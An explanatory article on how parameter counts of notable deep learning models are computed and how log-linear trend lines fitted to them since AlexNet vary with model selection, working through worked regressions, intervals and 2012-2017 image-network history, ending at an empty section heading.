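# Growth in the parameter counts of notable deep learning models since AlexNet, and how the trend lines fitted to them have fared

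## What a parameter count is and where the figures come from

A parameter is a number inside a machine learning model that training adjusts. Researchers often call parameters "weights", and the number of them is the most widely quoted measure of a model's size. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, had 60 million. The largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) as of July 2026, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, about 47,000 times as many. Between those dates, analysts plotted the sizes of landmark models on a logarithmic scale and fitted straight lines to them, which represent exponential growth. The steepest of these lines rose far above the sizes that models actually reached. How far to trust any of the lines depends first on what the parameter counts include and who chose the models.

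### Counting AlexNet

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, which multiplies the signal passing along it, and most units also have a bias, a number added to their total. The parameters are the weights and biases. *Records*, the field guide to a large public database maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, defines them this way.

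The count depends heavily on the type of layer. In a fully connected layer, every input connects to every output, so a layer with N inputs and M outputs has N × M weights. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so its count doesn't depend on the size of the image. It is the number of filters times the area of each filter times the number of input channels.

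AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A tutorial from MIT (2019) gives the filter shapes, and in the code in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, the first fully connected layer takes 256 × 6 × 6 = 9,216 inputs. The number of weights in each layer is the product of its dimensions.

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 | 34,848 |
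| Convolution 2 | 256 × 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,200 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 | 884,736 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 192 | 663,552 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 × 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,368 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 × 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 4,096,000 |
| Total | | 60,954,656 |

Biases add only 10,568 parameters, bringing the total to just under 61 million. The three fully connected layers hold 96% of the weights, and the first alone holds 62%. In *CSC321 Lecture 12*, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto teaches this as a rule of thumb for convolutional networks of the period: most of the weights are in the fully connected layers, while most of the units and connections are in the convolutional layers.

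Published parameter counts for AlexNet differ, even though the network is well documented. Its original paper gives a rounded 60 million, MIT's tutorial gives 61 million, and PyTorch's slightly different variant has 61,100,840. Some write-ups give 62.4 million because they don't account for how AlexNet was split across two graphics processors. In three of its convolutional layers, each filter received only the channels held on its own processor, which halves the weights in those layers. Evan Shelhamer used the halved figure for the second layer when he answered Sam's (2016) forum question, *counting no. of flops for a single iteration of alexnet*. A reader called the halving a mistake in 2017, and in May 2018 someone in the thread first suggested the two processors as the reason. The 4% disagreement is too small to see on a logarithmic chart and doesn't affect the trend.

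### The transformer formula

Nearly all large language models since 2018 are transformers, and their counts follow from two numbers. One is the number of layers. The other is the width, d, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. (A token is the unit of text, often a piece of a word, that a language model reads and writes.)

Each layer has two main parts. The attention block, which moves information between tokens, uses four square matrices of size d × d, for 4d² parameters. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It usually expands the token's representation to four times the width and shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 4d² each, or 8d² in all. Both figures follow from the layer-by-layer formulas in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Adding them gives

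parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion parameters, and the published size is 175 billion. Most of the difference is the embedding table, which stores a list of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

The approximation is worse for small models, because the embedding table makes up a larger share of their parameters. The big version of the original 2017 transformer, a translation model, had six encoder layers, six decoder layers and a width of 1,024. Each decoder layer contains a second attention block, so one encoder layer and one decoder layer together have 28d² parameters, where the formula gives 24d². Six such pairs have about 176 million parameters. The reported size is 213 million, and embeddings account for nearly all of the difference.

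Arithmetic of this kind lets outsiders fill gaps in the historical record. Epoch AI uses it when a developer describes a model's architecture but doesn't give the total parameter count. It doesn't work when the developer also keeps the architecture secret, which became common among leading companies after 2022.

### Total and active parameters

AlexNet and GPT-3 are dense models, meaning they use all their parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. It has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, in place of the single block in each layer of a dense transformer, and a small learned router picks a few experts for each token. Such a model therefore has two parameter counts, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses to process one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the end of 2024, stores 671 billion parameters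 and activates 37 billion, according to the cloud company Vercel.

DeepSeek-V3 is 3.8 times as large as GPT-3 by total parameters but less than a quarter of the size by active parameters, so whether this counts as growth depends on which figure is used. DeepSeek-V3's two figures differ by a factor of about 18, or 1.26 orders of magnitude, which is a wide gap on any chart of the period. Dense models did not require this choice, because their computation per token rose in step with their parameter count. The essay *Mixture of Experts* (2025) explains that sparsity, the practice of using only part of a network at a time, lets designers choose the ratio between parameters and computation.

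I don't think the evidence justifies treating a model's active parameter count as its true size and its total count as inflated.

Every expert has to be held in memory, whether or not the router picks it. Raschka warns that a model with 22 billion active parameters will not necessarily run as fast as a dense model with 22 billion parameters. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that, when generating text from short prompts, a model that activates an eighth of its parameters costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size, or four times what one would expect from the active count alone.

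*MoE Model Sparsity*, a set of charts drawn from the models' configuration files and technical reports, shows the active share of parameters falling over successive releases. As long as that continues, a trend line fitted to total parameters will rise faster than one fitted to active parameters for the same models.

### Epoch AI's dataset

The best-known charts of model size over time draw on a single dataset. Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón introduced it in 2021 in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, with 139 systems dating back to 1952. They chose systems for notability, a standard they called subjective, guided by citation counts above 1,000, awards and historical importance. When a paper presented a model in several sizes, they recorded the main version or the largest, and sometimes more than one.

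The rules have since become more formal. Under Epoch AI's *Inclusion* criteria, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, typically on a recognised benchmark
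- historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff

The database's main page still gives the older threshold of 1,000 citations. For a family of related models, Epoch now prefers the version whose training used the most compute, meaning arithmetic operations. That is usually, but not necessarily, the largest version.

An Epoch AI update that added GPT-4 took the dataset past 700 notable models. By 13 June 2026 the database held 3,545 models of all kinds, and a later count has 3,731. Comparing 3,731 with the original 139 exaggerates the growth, because only 1,128 of the models now in the database meet a notability criterion. The database lists a parameter count for 2,377 of the 3,731 models, or 64%.

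Any trend line starting at AlexNet is based on a much smaller sample in its early years than in its later ones. In June 2026, Epoch's data included 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018, compared with 1,801 language models and 536 vision models since 2018.

Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón acknowledged several biases in their first version. It favoured academic papers over commercial systems, recent work over old, English over other languages, vision, language and games over other fields, and systems that the three of them found interesting. They expected errors and offered readers $5 for each one they found. They also tended to include papers that stated their parameter counts plainly, especially those that tested how large a model could be. This bias matters most here because a sample that leans towards such models represents the upper edge of the field better than its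 middle, and it can tilt a fitted line if those models cluster in certain years.

Epoch also grades its confidence in each record. It expects, with 90% probability, a "Confident" record to be right within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. But each record gets a single grade for training compute, parameters and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain. A model with an exactly known parameter count can therefore be graded "Speculative" because its training time is unknown.

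Many readers meet these figures through Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts on global trends. It published a page on them, *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), and has since included parameters in a combined chart, *Notable AI models*, alongside training compute and training data. The site processes Epoch's data, for instance by standardising names and converting units, but does not count parameters itself, so agreement between the two charts does not independently confirm either.

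### What a count leaves out

Epoch's three authors used parameter counts partly because papers usually report them or describe enough of the architecture to estimate them. They considered training compute and training dataset size arguably more important for understanding progress.

Parameter count and computation can be only loosely related even within one network, as in AlexNet. Its first convolutional layer has 34,848 weights but applies them at 3,025 positions in the image, which takes about 105 million multiplications. The first fully connected layer has over a thousand times as many weights but uses each only once, which takes about 38 million. By Shelhamer's figures, the convolutional layers hold 4% of the weights and account for 92% of the multiplications.

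For transformers, parameter count is more closely linked to training compute, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Epoch usually estimates it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, counting only active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. For Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Training the model on half as many tokens would have halved the compute without changing the parameter count.

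A larger count also does not mean a better model. GoogLeNet, which appeared two years after AlexNet, dropped the big fully connected layers and had a small fraction of AlexNet's parameters. Grosse lists its error rate on the ImageNet test, which allows five guesses per picture, as 6.6%, against 16.4% for AlexNet. He adds that having fewer parameters helped the network generalise to new images, since a model with too many parameters for its data can fit the training examples too closely.

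Comparisons across fields are the least reliable. The largest system in the 2021 dataset was a Facebook recommendation model with 12 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as Kimi K3. Such models keep most of their parameters in embedding tables, and the system looks up only a few rows of these for each request. Epoch's formulas assign an embedding table its full number of parameters and zero operations.

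## How a trend line is fitted to parameter counts

A log-linear trend line is a straight line fitted to the base-10 logarithms of the parameter counts, plotted against publication date. On this scale, 60 million becomes 7.78 and 175 billion becomes 11.24. One unit is an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. If parameter counts grow by the same percentage every year, the points lie along a straight line whose slope is the growth rate in OOMs per year.

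Without the logarithms, the largest model would dominate the fit. GPT-3 is ten times the size of any earlier language model, and the difference between 7 million and 138 million parameters is negligible next to a gap of 150 billion. On the logarithmic scale, a model with ten times as many parameters as the line predicts counts exactly as much as one with a tenth as many.

The assumption behind the method is

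log₁₀(parameters) = a + b × t + ε

where t is the date in years, b is the slope, a is a constant, and ε is a random deviation with the same typical size at every date. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, used this model on 238 parameter counts, leaving out the constant when they wrote it down. It assumes that growth is steady and that the deviations from it are independent of each other.

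The standard way to choose the line is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Writing y for the logarithm of a count, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages of the dates and the logarithms, the slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The doubling time follows directly. Doubling a number adds 0.301 to its logarithm, so the line doubles every 0.301 / b years.

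### Twelve landmarks

Twelve well-known models, from AlexNet to GPT-3, are enough to show the whole procedure. The first four recognize images and the other eight process language.

The example takes the sizes of AlexNet and the big transformer from their original papers, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) gives 138 million parameters for the University of Oxford's VGG-16. A later survey, *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), wrongly gives that figure for the deeper VGG-19, which has 144 million. PyTorch lists 60.2 million for ResNet-152, the deepest of the ImageNet networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). *BERT* (2018) gives 340 million for BERT-Large. The remaining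 sizes are the commonly published ones.

GoogLeNet is the only model in the example whose parameter count is unclear. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) states that it had a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters, which would be 5 million, but the layer counts in the paper's own table add up to 6.8 million. The example uses 6.8 million. Using 5 million would raise the slope from 0.413 to 0.419.

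Each date is the month of the paper or announcement, except AlexNet's, which is the month of the ImageNet competition it won. The last three columns come from the fitted line.

| Model | Date | Parameters | log₁₀ | Size on the line | Residual (OOMs) | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sep 2012 | 60 million | 7.78 | 6.2 million | +0.99 | 9.7 times above |
| VGG-16 | Sep 2014 | 138 million | 8.14 | 42 million | +0.52 | 3.3 times above |
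| GoogLeNet | Sep 2014 | 6.8 million | 6.83 | 42 million | −0.79 | 6.1 times below |
| ResNet-152 | Dec 2015 | 60.2 million | 7.78 | 137 million | −0.36 | 2.3 times below |
| Transformer (big) | Jun 2017 | 213 million | 8.33 | 570 million | −0.43 | 2.7 times below |
| GPT-1 | Jun 2018 | 117 million | 8.07 | 1.5 billion | −1.10 | 12.6 times below |
| BERT-Large | Oct 2018 | 340 million | 8.53 | 2.0 billion | −0.78 | 6.0 times below |
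| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 1.5 billion | 9.18 | 2.8 billion | −0.27 | 1.9 times below |
| Megatron-LM | Sep 2019 | 8.3 billion | 9.92 | 4.9 billion | +0.23 | 1.7 times above |
| T5-11B | Oct 2019 | 11 billion | 10.04 | 5.3 billion | +0.32 | 2.1 times above |
| Turing-NLG | Feb 2020 | 17 billion | 10.23 | 7.2 billion | +0.37 | 2.4 times above |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 11.24 | 9.2 billion | +1.28 | 19 times above |

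The average date is August 2017 and the average logarithm is 8.84, which corresponds to 690 million parameters. The top of the slope formula comes to 29.41 and the bottom to 71.13, so the slope is 29.41 / 71.13 = 0.413 OOMs per year. That is growth by a factor of 2.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.301 / 0.413 = 0.73 years, or 8.7 months. With t counted from September 2012, the line is

log₁₀(parameters) = 6.79 + 0.413 × t

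A model's residual is the logarithm of its parameter count minus the line's value at the same date. GPT-3's residual is 11.24 − 9.96 = 1.28, and 10 to the power 1.28 is 19, so GPT-3 had 19 times as many parameters as the line gives for May 2020.

R² is the usual measure of how closely the points follow the line. It compares the sum of the squared residuals, here 6.00, with the sum of the squared distances of the points from their average, here 18.15. This gives R² = 1 − 6.00 / 18.15 = 0.67, so the line accounts for two thirds of the variation in the logarithms.

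R² depends on how many years the data cover as well as on how tightly the points cluster around the line. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted lines of this kind to training compute. Moving the start of its modern period from 2010 to 2012 barely changed the doubling time, from 5.6 to 5.7 months, but lowered R² from 0.70 to 0.58. A long period of growth gives a high R² even when individual models are far from the line, so R² is a poor guide to whether a ten-year fit or a four-year fit describes its models better.

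### The slope and the next model

A different choice of twelve models would have given a different slope. The textbook estimate of this uncertainty starts from the typical size of a residual, s = √(6.00 / 10) = 0.77 OOMs, a factor of about 6. The divisor is 10 rather than 12 because fitting the line uses the data to set two numbers, the slope and the constant. Dividing s by the square root of 71.13 gives a standard error of 0.092 for the slope, and a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.62 OOMs per year. This interval corresponds to doubling times of 6 to 17 months.

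Many analysts instead use a bootstrap, which needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the scatter. The computer draws twelve models at random from the twelve, putting each back after drawing it, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a line to the new set, records the slope and repeats this, typically a thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded slopes form the interval. With only twelve models, each is missing from 35% of the sets, and leaving out some models changes the slope a lot. The slope is 0.53 without AlexNet and 0.35 without GPT-3.

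Sevilla and colleagues used 1,000 draws. Because many of their compute figures were estimates, they also multiplied each figure by a random number between ½ and 2 in every draw. They chose this range because two methods of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much. For parameter counts, this step matters only where a developer hasn't published the count or the architecture. Even then it adds little to the scatter, because random errors of that size have a standard deviation of about 0.17 OOMs, against 0.77 for the residuals in the example.

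A confidence interval for the slope says nothing direct about how large the next notable model will be. That takes a prediction interval, which includes the scatter of individual models around the line as well as the uncertainty of the line itself. For a date t₀ and n models, its half-width is

2.23 × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

where 2.23 is the multiplier for 95% coverage with twelve points. The second and third terms under the root represent the uncertainty of the line, and the 1 represents the scatter of a single new model.

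The example line gives 24 billion parameters for May 2021, a year after GPT-3. The uncertainty in the line itself at that date is ±0.91 OOMs, or 2.9 billion to 192 billion. The interval for a new model also includes the scatter of individual models around the line, which widens it to ±1.95 OOMs, or about 270 million to 2.1 trillion. Almost any language model that a large company might have released that year would have fallen inside this wider interval.

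With a hundred times as many models, spread over the same dates and scattered just as widely, the uncertainty of the trend line would shrink to about ±0.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but the prediction interval for an individual model would still be ±1.5 OOMs, a factor of 33 in either direction. Published intervals for slopes and doubling times usually describe only the uncertainty of the line, so a reader who treats "doubling every 5 to 7 months" as a forecast for individual models will be badly overconfident.

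### The bend

The prediction interval is only valid if the residuals are random, and in the example they aren't. In order of date, AlexNet and VGG-16 are above the line, the next six models are below it, and the last four are above it. Random scatter would mix the positive and negative residuals. Fitting a straight line to a curve that bends upwards produces this pattern, because the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

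A large residual in the table therefore doesn't always mean that a model was unusually large or small. GPT-1 is below the line by a factor of 12.6, mostly because the later language models pull the line up. But GPT-3's residual is more than three times that of Turing-NLG, which appeared only three months earlier, and a smooth bend in the trend would not account for all of that difference.

The simplest fix is to split the data and fit two lines. The five models up to the big transformer give a slope of 0.12 OOMs per year, a doubling time of 29 months. The seven from GPT-1 onwards give 1.51 OOMs per year, a doubling time of 2.4 months. The sum of squared residuals falls from 6.00 to 1.36. In June 2018 the two lines nearly meet, at 154 million parameters on the early one and 114 million on the late one, so the data look like a change in growth rate rather than a sudden jump in size.

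The single slope of 0.41 combines two growth rates, 0.12 and 1.51, and is close to neither. No group of models in the table grew at a rate of 0.41 for long.

That doesn't make the two-line fit trustworthy, because its break was placed where the residuals suggested, and choosing the best place to break a line always improves the fit, even in random data. The two lines also use four fitted numbers for twelve points. The steeper line rests on seven models from a period of under two years, all of them language models famous partly for their size. Villalobos and colleagues, who also put their break in 2018, found a gentler slope of 0.9 OOMs per year for the 129 models after it.

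### How the choice of models moves the slope

The same twelve models give very different answers depending on which of them the analyst keeps.

| Models included | Number | Slope (OOMs per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 0.41 | 8.7 months |
| All but AlexNet | 11 | 0.53 | 6.8 months |
| All but GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.37 | 9.7 months |
| All but GPT-3 | 11 | 0.35 | 10.2 months |
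| Only those larger than every earlier one | 9 | 0.36 | 10.0 months |
| Only image networks | 4 | −0.02 | none |
| Only language models | 8 | 1.03 | 3.5 months |

The choice of field affects the fitted slope most. Parameter counts show no growth across the four image networks but double every 3.5 months across the eight language models. Much of the slope in the full set comes from switching from image networks to language models partway through. This is obvious on a chart that colours its points by field, but not from the fitted line alone.

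Dropping a model as an outlier needs a reason other than its distance from the line. Villalobos and colleagues had one for setting aside a large version of Word2Vec, which has around 10 billion parameters and appears in their data for 2014. Word2Vec is essentially one large embedding table and uses its parameters differently from most of the other systems. There is no comparable reason to drop GPT-3, although doing so would lower the slope. AlexNet is harder to judge. It was a landmark, but it also has more influence on the line than any other model because nothing else in the set is within two years of it.

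Restricting a sample to record-setters, the models larger than everything before them, focuses it on the leading edge but makes the result fragile, since one enormous model can stop its successors from qualifying for years. Sevilla and colleagues met this problem in training compute with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from Google DeepMind. With both programs included, only seven models set records between 2016 and 2022. Without them, later models qualified, bringing the total to nine, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.93. Their table gives doubling times of 8.5 months with the two programs and 7.5 without, though their text puts the first figure at a year. They advised against fitting lines to records in general, arguing that such lines reflect occasional expensive projects more than the underlying trend.

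A database's definition of a large model can also change a trend line's slope. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute at its release, and "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The frontier threshold rises over time, so a line through frontier models tracks those trained with the most compute in each period. The large-scale threshold is fixed, so only exceptional models pass it in the early years, while ordinary ones pass it later. As a result, a line through large-scale models rises more slowly than the field as a whole.

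### Eras and scales in training compute

The fullest published demonstration of these effects uses training compute rather than parameters. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and divided their history into three eras. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 on. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, they saw a separate group of large-scale models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest and doubled more slowly, about every 10 months.

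Earlier analysts had reached quite different results. Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months using 15 systems from 2012 to 2018. Lyzhov extended their data and found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting a single line through two groups. To test this, they split their own data at AlphaZero, DeepMind's December 2017 program for Go, chess and shogi.

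| Period | Models | Slope (OOMs per year) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero | 31 | 1.0 | 3.7 months | 0.48 |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 62 | 0.8 | 4.5 months | 0.36 |
| AlexNet to February 2022 | 93 | 0.6 | 5.7 months | 0.60 |

The lines fitted separately to each half are both steeper than the single line fitted to the whole period, because separate lines don't have to meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, and this drop by a factor of 20 flattens the single line.

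They attribute the drop to the early fit, which mixed ordinary models with a few extraordinarily expensive ones at its end. They cite an estimated cost of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, against $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later. Separating the expensive models does remove much of the drop. But among the remaining, regular-scale models, the lines fitted to the two halves still have slopes of 0.8 and 0.9, while the line fitted to the whole has a slope of only 0.6, and the second line still starts at about a fifth of the value where the first one ends. This could be noise, since the uncertainty intervals overlap. It could also come from the sample, because the researchers relied on their own judgement of which systems from 2020 onwards were notable, as those systems had had little time to gather citations.

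The division into scales also calls for some caution because sorting points into high and low ones before fitting reduces the scatter within each group, whether or not the groups are really different. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye, then set a threshold to match, calling a model large-scale if its compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average of its contemporaries. For 2016 to 2022, R² is 0.33 for all models together, 0.48 for the regular ones and 0.66 for the large ones, and at least part of that improvement comes from the sorting.

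Moving the threshold, on the other hand, had little effect on the doubling times. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 increased the large-scale group from 20 models to 32, but its doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, and that of the regular models from 6.0 to 6.7 months. The researchers wrote, however, that they were not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

Fields differed less in compute than they do in the twelve-model example. Doubling times since 2009 were 6.0 months for vision and 4.8 for language. For games the central estimate was 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5. The lower bound is negative because the doubling time is 0.301 divided by the slope, so it grows without limit as the slope approaches zero and turns negative when the line falls. The 13 game-playing systems were so scattered that the data could not rule out zero growth. In such cases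 the slope's own interval, here 0.0 to 1.1 OOMs per year, is more useful.

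## 2012 to 2017: image networks and slow growth

In the three years after AlexNet, the leading image networks became far more accurate without becoming larger. They competed in the annual ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.3 million labelled examples. ResNet-152, from 2015, has almost the same number of parameters as AlexNet, but by then the error rate in the contest had fallen by more than three quarters.

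| Network | Year | Parameters | Convolutional weights | Fully connected weights | Error of the contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 61 million | 2.3 million | 58.6 million | 16.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 138 million | 14.7 million | 123.6 million | 7.32% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.8 million | 5.8 million | 1.0 million | 6.66% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 60.2 million | 58.0 million | 2.0 million | 3.57% |

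The weight counts were calculated by multiplying out the published layer dimensions. AlexNet's error rate comes from Grosse, and the others come from He and colleagues. Each contest entry averaged the predictions of several networks, which lowers the error somewhat. A single ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49% on the validation images.

### How the networks stayed small

VGG-16 is the largest of the four, but its depth accounts for little of its size. Simonyan and Zisserman built versions with 11 to 19 layers, all ending in the same three fully connected layers. The error fell with depth until it levelled off at 19 layers. The eight extra convolutional layers raised the parameter count only from 133 million to 144 million, because their filters were small. Three stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters cover the same 7 × 7 patch of the image as one layer of 7 × 7 filters, but with C channels throughout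 they need 27C² weights rather than 49C².

VGG-16's first fully connected layer holds 74% of the network's parameters. It takes 25,088 inputs from the last convolutional stage, compared with 9,216 in AlexNet, and connects them to 4,096 units, which requires 25,088 × 4,096 ≈ 103 million weights.

Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, had already shown how to do without fully connected layers. Their network's last convolutional stage produces one map of the image for each category, and the category's score is the average of its map, which takes no parameters to compute. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, this global average pooling gave an error of 10.41%. A fully connected layer gave 11.59%, or 10.88% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) attributes the network's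 small size, compared with AlexNet and VGG, mainly to the missing fully connected layers, and notes that people were surprised that averaging didn't harm accuracy.

GoogLeNet and ResNet average their final feature maps and then apply one small fully connected layer, which has 1,024 × 1,000 weights in GoogLeNet. Szegedy and colleagues found that the switch to averaging improved top-1 accuracy by about 0.6%. The same change would shrink VGG-16 to about 15 million parameters.

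GoogLeNet's other way of saving parameters is the 1 × 1 convolution, which also comes from Lin and colleagues. A 1 × 1 filter combines the channels at a single position in the image. A layer with fewer of these filters than input channels reduces the number of channels before larger filters, which need more weights per channel, are applied. GoogLeNet's last module applies 128 filters of size 5 × 5 to an input with 832 channels. Applying them directly would take 2.66 million weights, more than all of AlexNet's convolutional layers combined. GoogLeNet first reduces the 832 channels to 48, and the two steps together take 194,000 weights.

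Szegedy and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping the network small. More parameters make overfitting more likely when labelled images are scarce, and computation grows with the square of the number of filters when consecutive layers widen together. They designed most of their models to use no more than 1.5 billion multiplications per image, to make them practical outside a laboratory.

Making networks deeper than VGG or GoogLeNet could make them less accurate. Kaiming He and colleagues found that an ordinary 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one even on its own training images, which ruled out overfitting as the cause. They addressed this with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The block then has to learn only the difference between the two, and if no change is needed, training can push its weights towards zero. The addition has no parameters, so residual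 connections cut the 34-layer network's first-guess error from 28.54% to 25.03% without changing its parameter count.

For their deepest networks, He and colleagues combined residual connections with 1 × 1 convolutions. A typical early block reduces 256 channels to 64, applies 3 × 3 filters and expands the result back to 256, using about 70,000 weights. Two ordinary 3 × 3 layers working on all 256 channels would use 1.18 million. This saving allowed ResNet-152 to have 152 layers with fewer than half of VGG-16's parameters.

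Larger networks of the same design were still more accurate, but a better design improved accuracy more than a larger size did. ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, had a top-5 error of 6.71%, while the larger ResNet-152 had 5.71% in the same test. VGG-16 had an error of 9.33%, despite having more than five times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

Although total parameter counts stayed flat, the convolutional part of the networks grew. Convolutional weights rose from 2.3 million in AlexNet to 58 million in ResNet-152, a factor of 25. A line fitted to the four networks' convolutional weights has a slope of 0.41 OOMs per year, compared with −0.02 for their total parameters. Four points are too few to establish a growth rate, but they suggest that designers kept enlarging the convolutional part and offset the increase by shrinking the fully connected part. They could not repeat that reduction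 after ResNet-152, whose fully connected layer holds only 3% of its weights.

The contest's fixed training set probably limited model sizes too. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network with 19.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. Its test error was 7.93%, against 6.43% for a 110-layer network with 1.7 million parameters. The two networks had similar training errors, and He's team attributed the gap in test error to overfitting. Simonyan and Zisserman likewise thought that models deeper than 19 layers might help on larger datasets.

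### Giants without successors

Much larger networks existed throughout these years. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) described a Google network with a billion parameters in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, nine months before AlexNet won its contest. They reported that other large networks of the time had around 10 million parameters. They trained theirs for three days on 1,000 machines, using 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, and one of its units learned to respond to faces. After further training with labels, the network identified objects from 22,000 ImageNet categories with 15.8% accuracy, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

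The network's size came largely from using separate weights at every position in the image, a design the field did not adopt. Each unit was connected to a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but because every connection had its own weight, writers can call it a billion-connection or a billion-parameter network interchangeably. If AlexNet's first layer worked this way, it would need 105 million weights instead of 34,848. AlexNet shared its weights across positions, learned from labelled images and ran on two graphics processors. The networks that followed it in the contest also used shared weights and labelled images.

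*Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) reports a still larger unsupervised image network, with 15 billion parameters, or 250 times AlexNet's count, in only three layers. The network seemed to pick out concepts such as cityscapes and aircraft, but memory and communication between machines had become serious constraints, even on the supercomputers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

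The large version of Word2Vec had around 10 billion parameters because of the size of its vocabulary. An embedding table with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases already has 900 million parameters. Adding rare words enlarges the table without making the model more complex. Epoch AI gives this as the reason language systems were historically larger than those in other fields, and cites Hiero, a translation system from 2005, as an earlier case.

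The largest of these outliers most resembles a modern language model. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) put a mixture-of-experts layer between two layers of a recurrent network, the type of language model that preceded the transformer. The biggest version had 131,072 experts with about a million parameters each, or 137 billion in total. It performed only about 8 million multiplications per word, not counting the output layer. Its total parameter count was therefore roughly 17,000 times its active count, compared with 18 times in DeepSeek-V3.

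Shazeer and colleagues trained a series of mixture-of-experts models on 100 billion words of news, all with about the same computation per word, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Perplexity improved up to 65,536 experts and 68 billion parameters, where it was 39% lower than that of an ordinary network with the same computation. It got worse at 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters. The researchers suggested that the layer had become too sparse. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since with four experts active at a time, each expert would process on average only about 3 million of the 100 billion words.

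The method did work at smaller sizes. A translation model with 8.7 billion parameters beat Google's existing system, which had 278 million, while using less than half the computation per word. On English to French it scored 40.56 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 39.22 for the existing system. But the method was hard to engineer. The router tended to send words to the same few experts, so Shazeer and colleagues had to add penalties to the training objective to spread the load. Each expert also received only a small fraction of every batch, which wastes the hardware unless the batches are very large. The transformer appeared five months later and replaced the recurrent networks around the layer. Shazeer and colleagues had already set a goal of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

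Any trend line for this period depends on whether the analyst includes unusually large models. The four image networks and the big transformer give a slope of 0.12 orders of magnitude per year. Adding the 137-billion-parameter model raises the slope to 0.45, which shortens the doubling time from 29 months to 8. Also adding the 2011 Google network lowers the slope to 0.19, because a very large model at the start of the period offsets one at the end.

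### The textbook line

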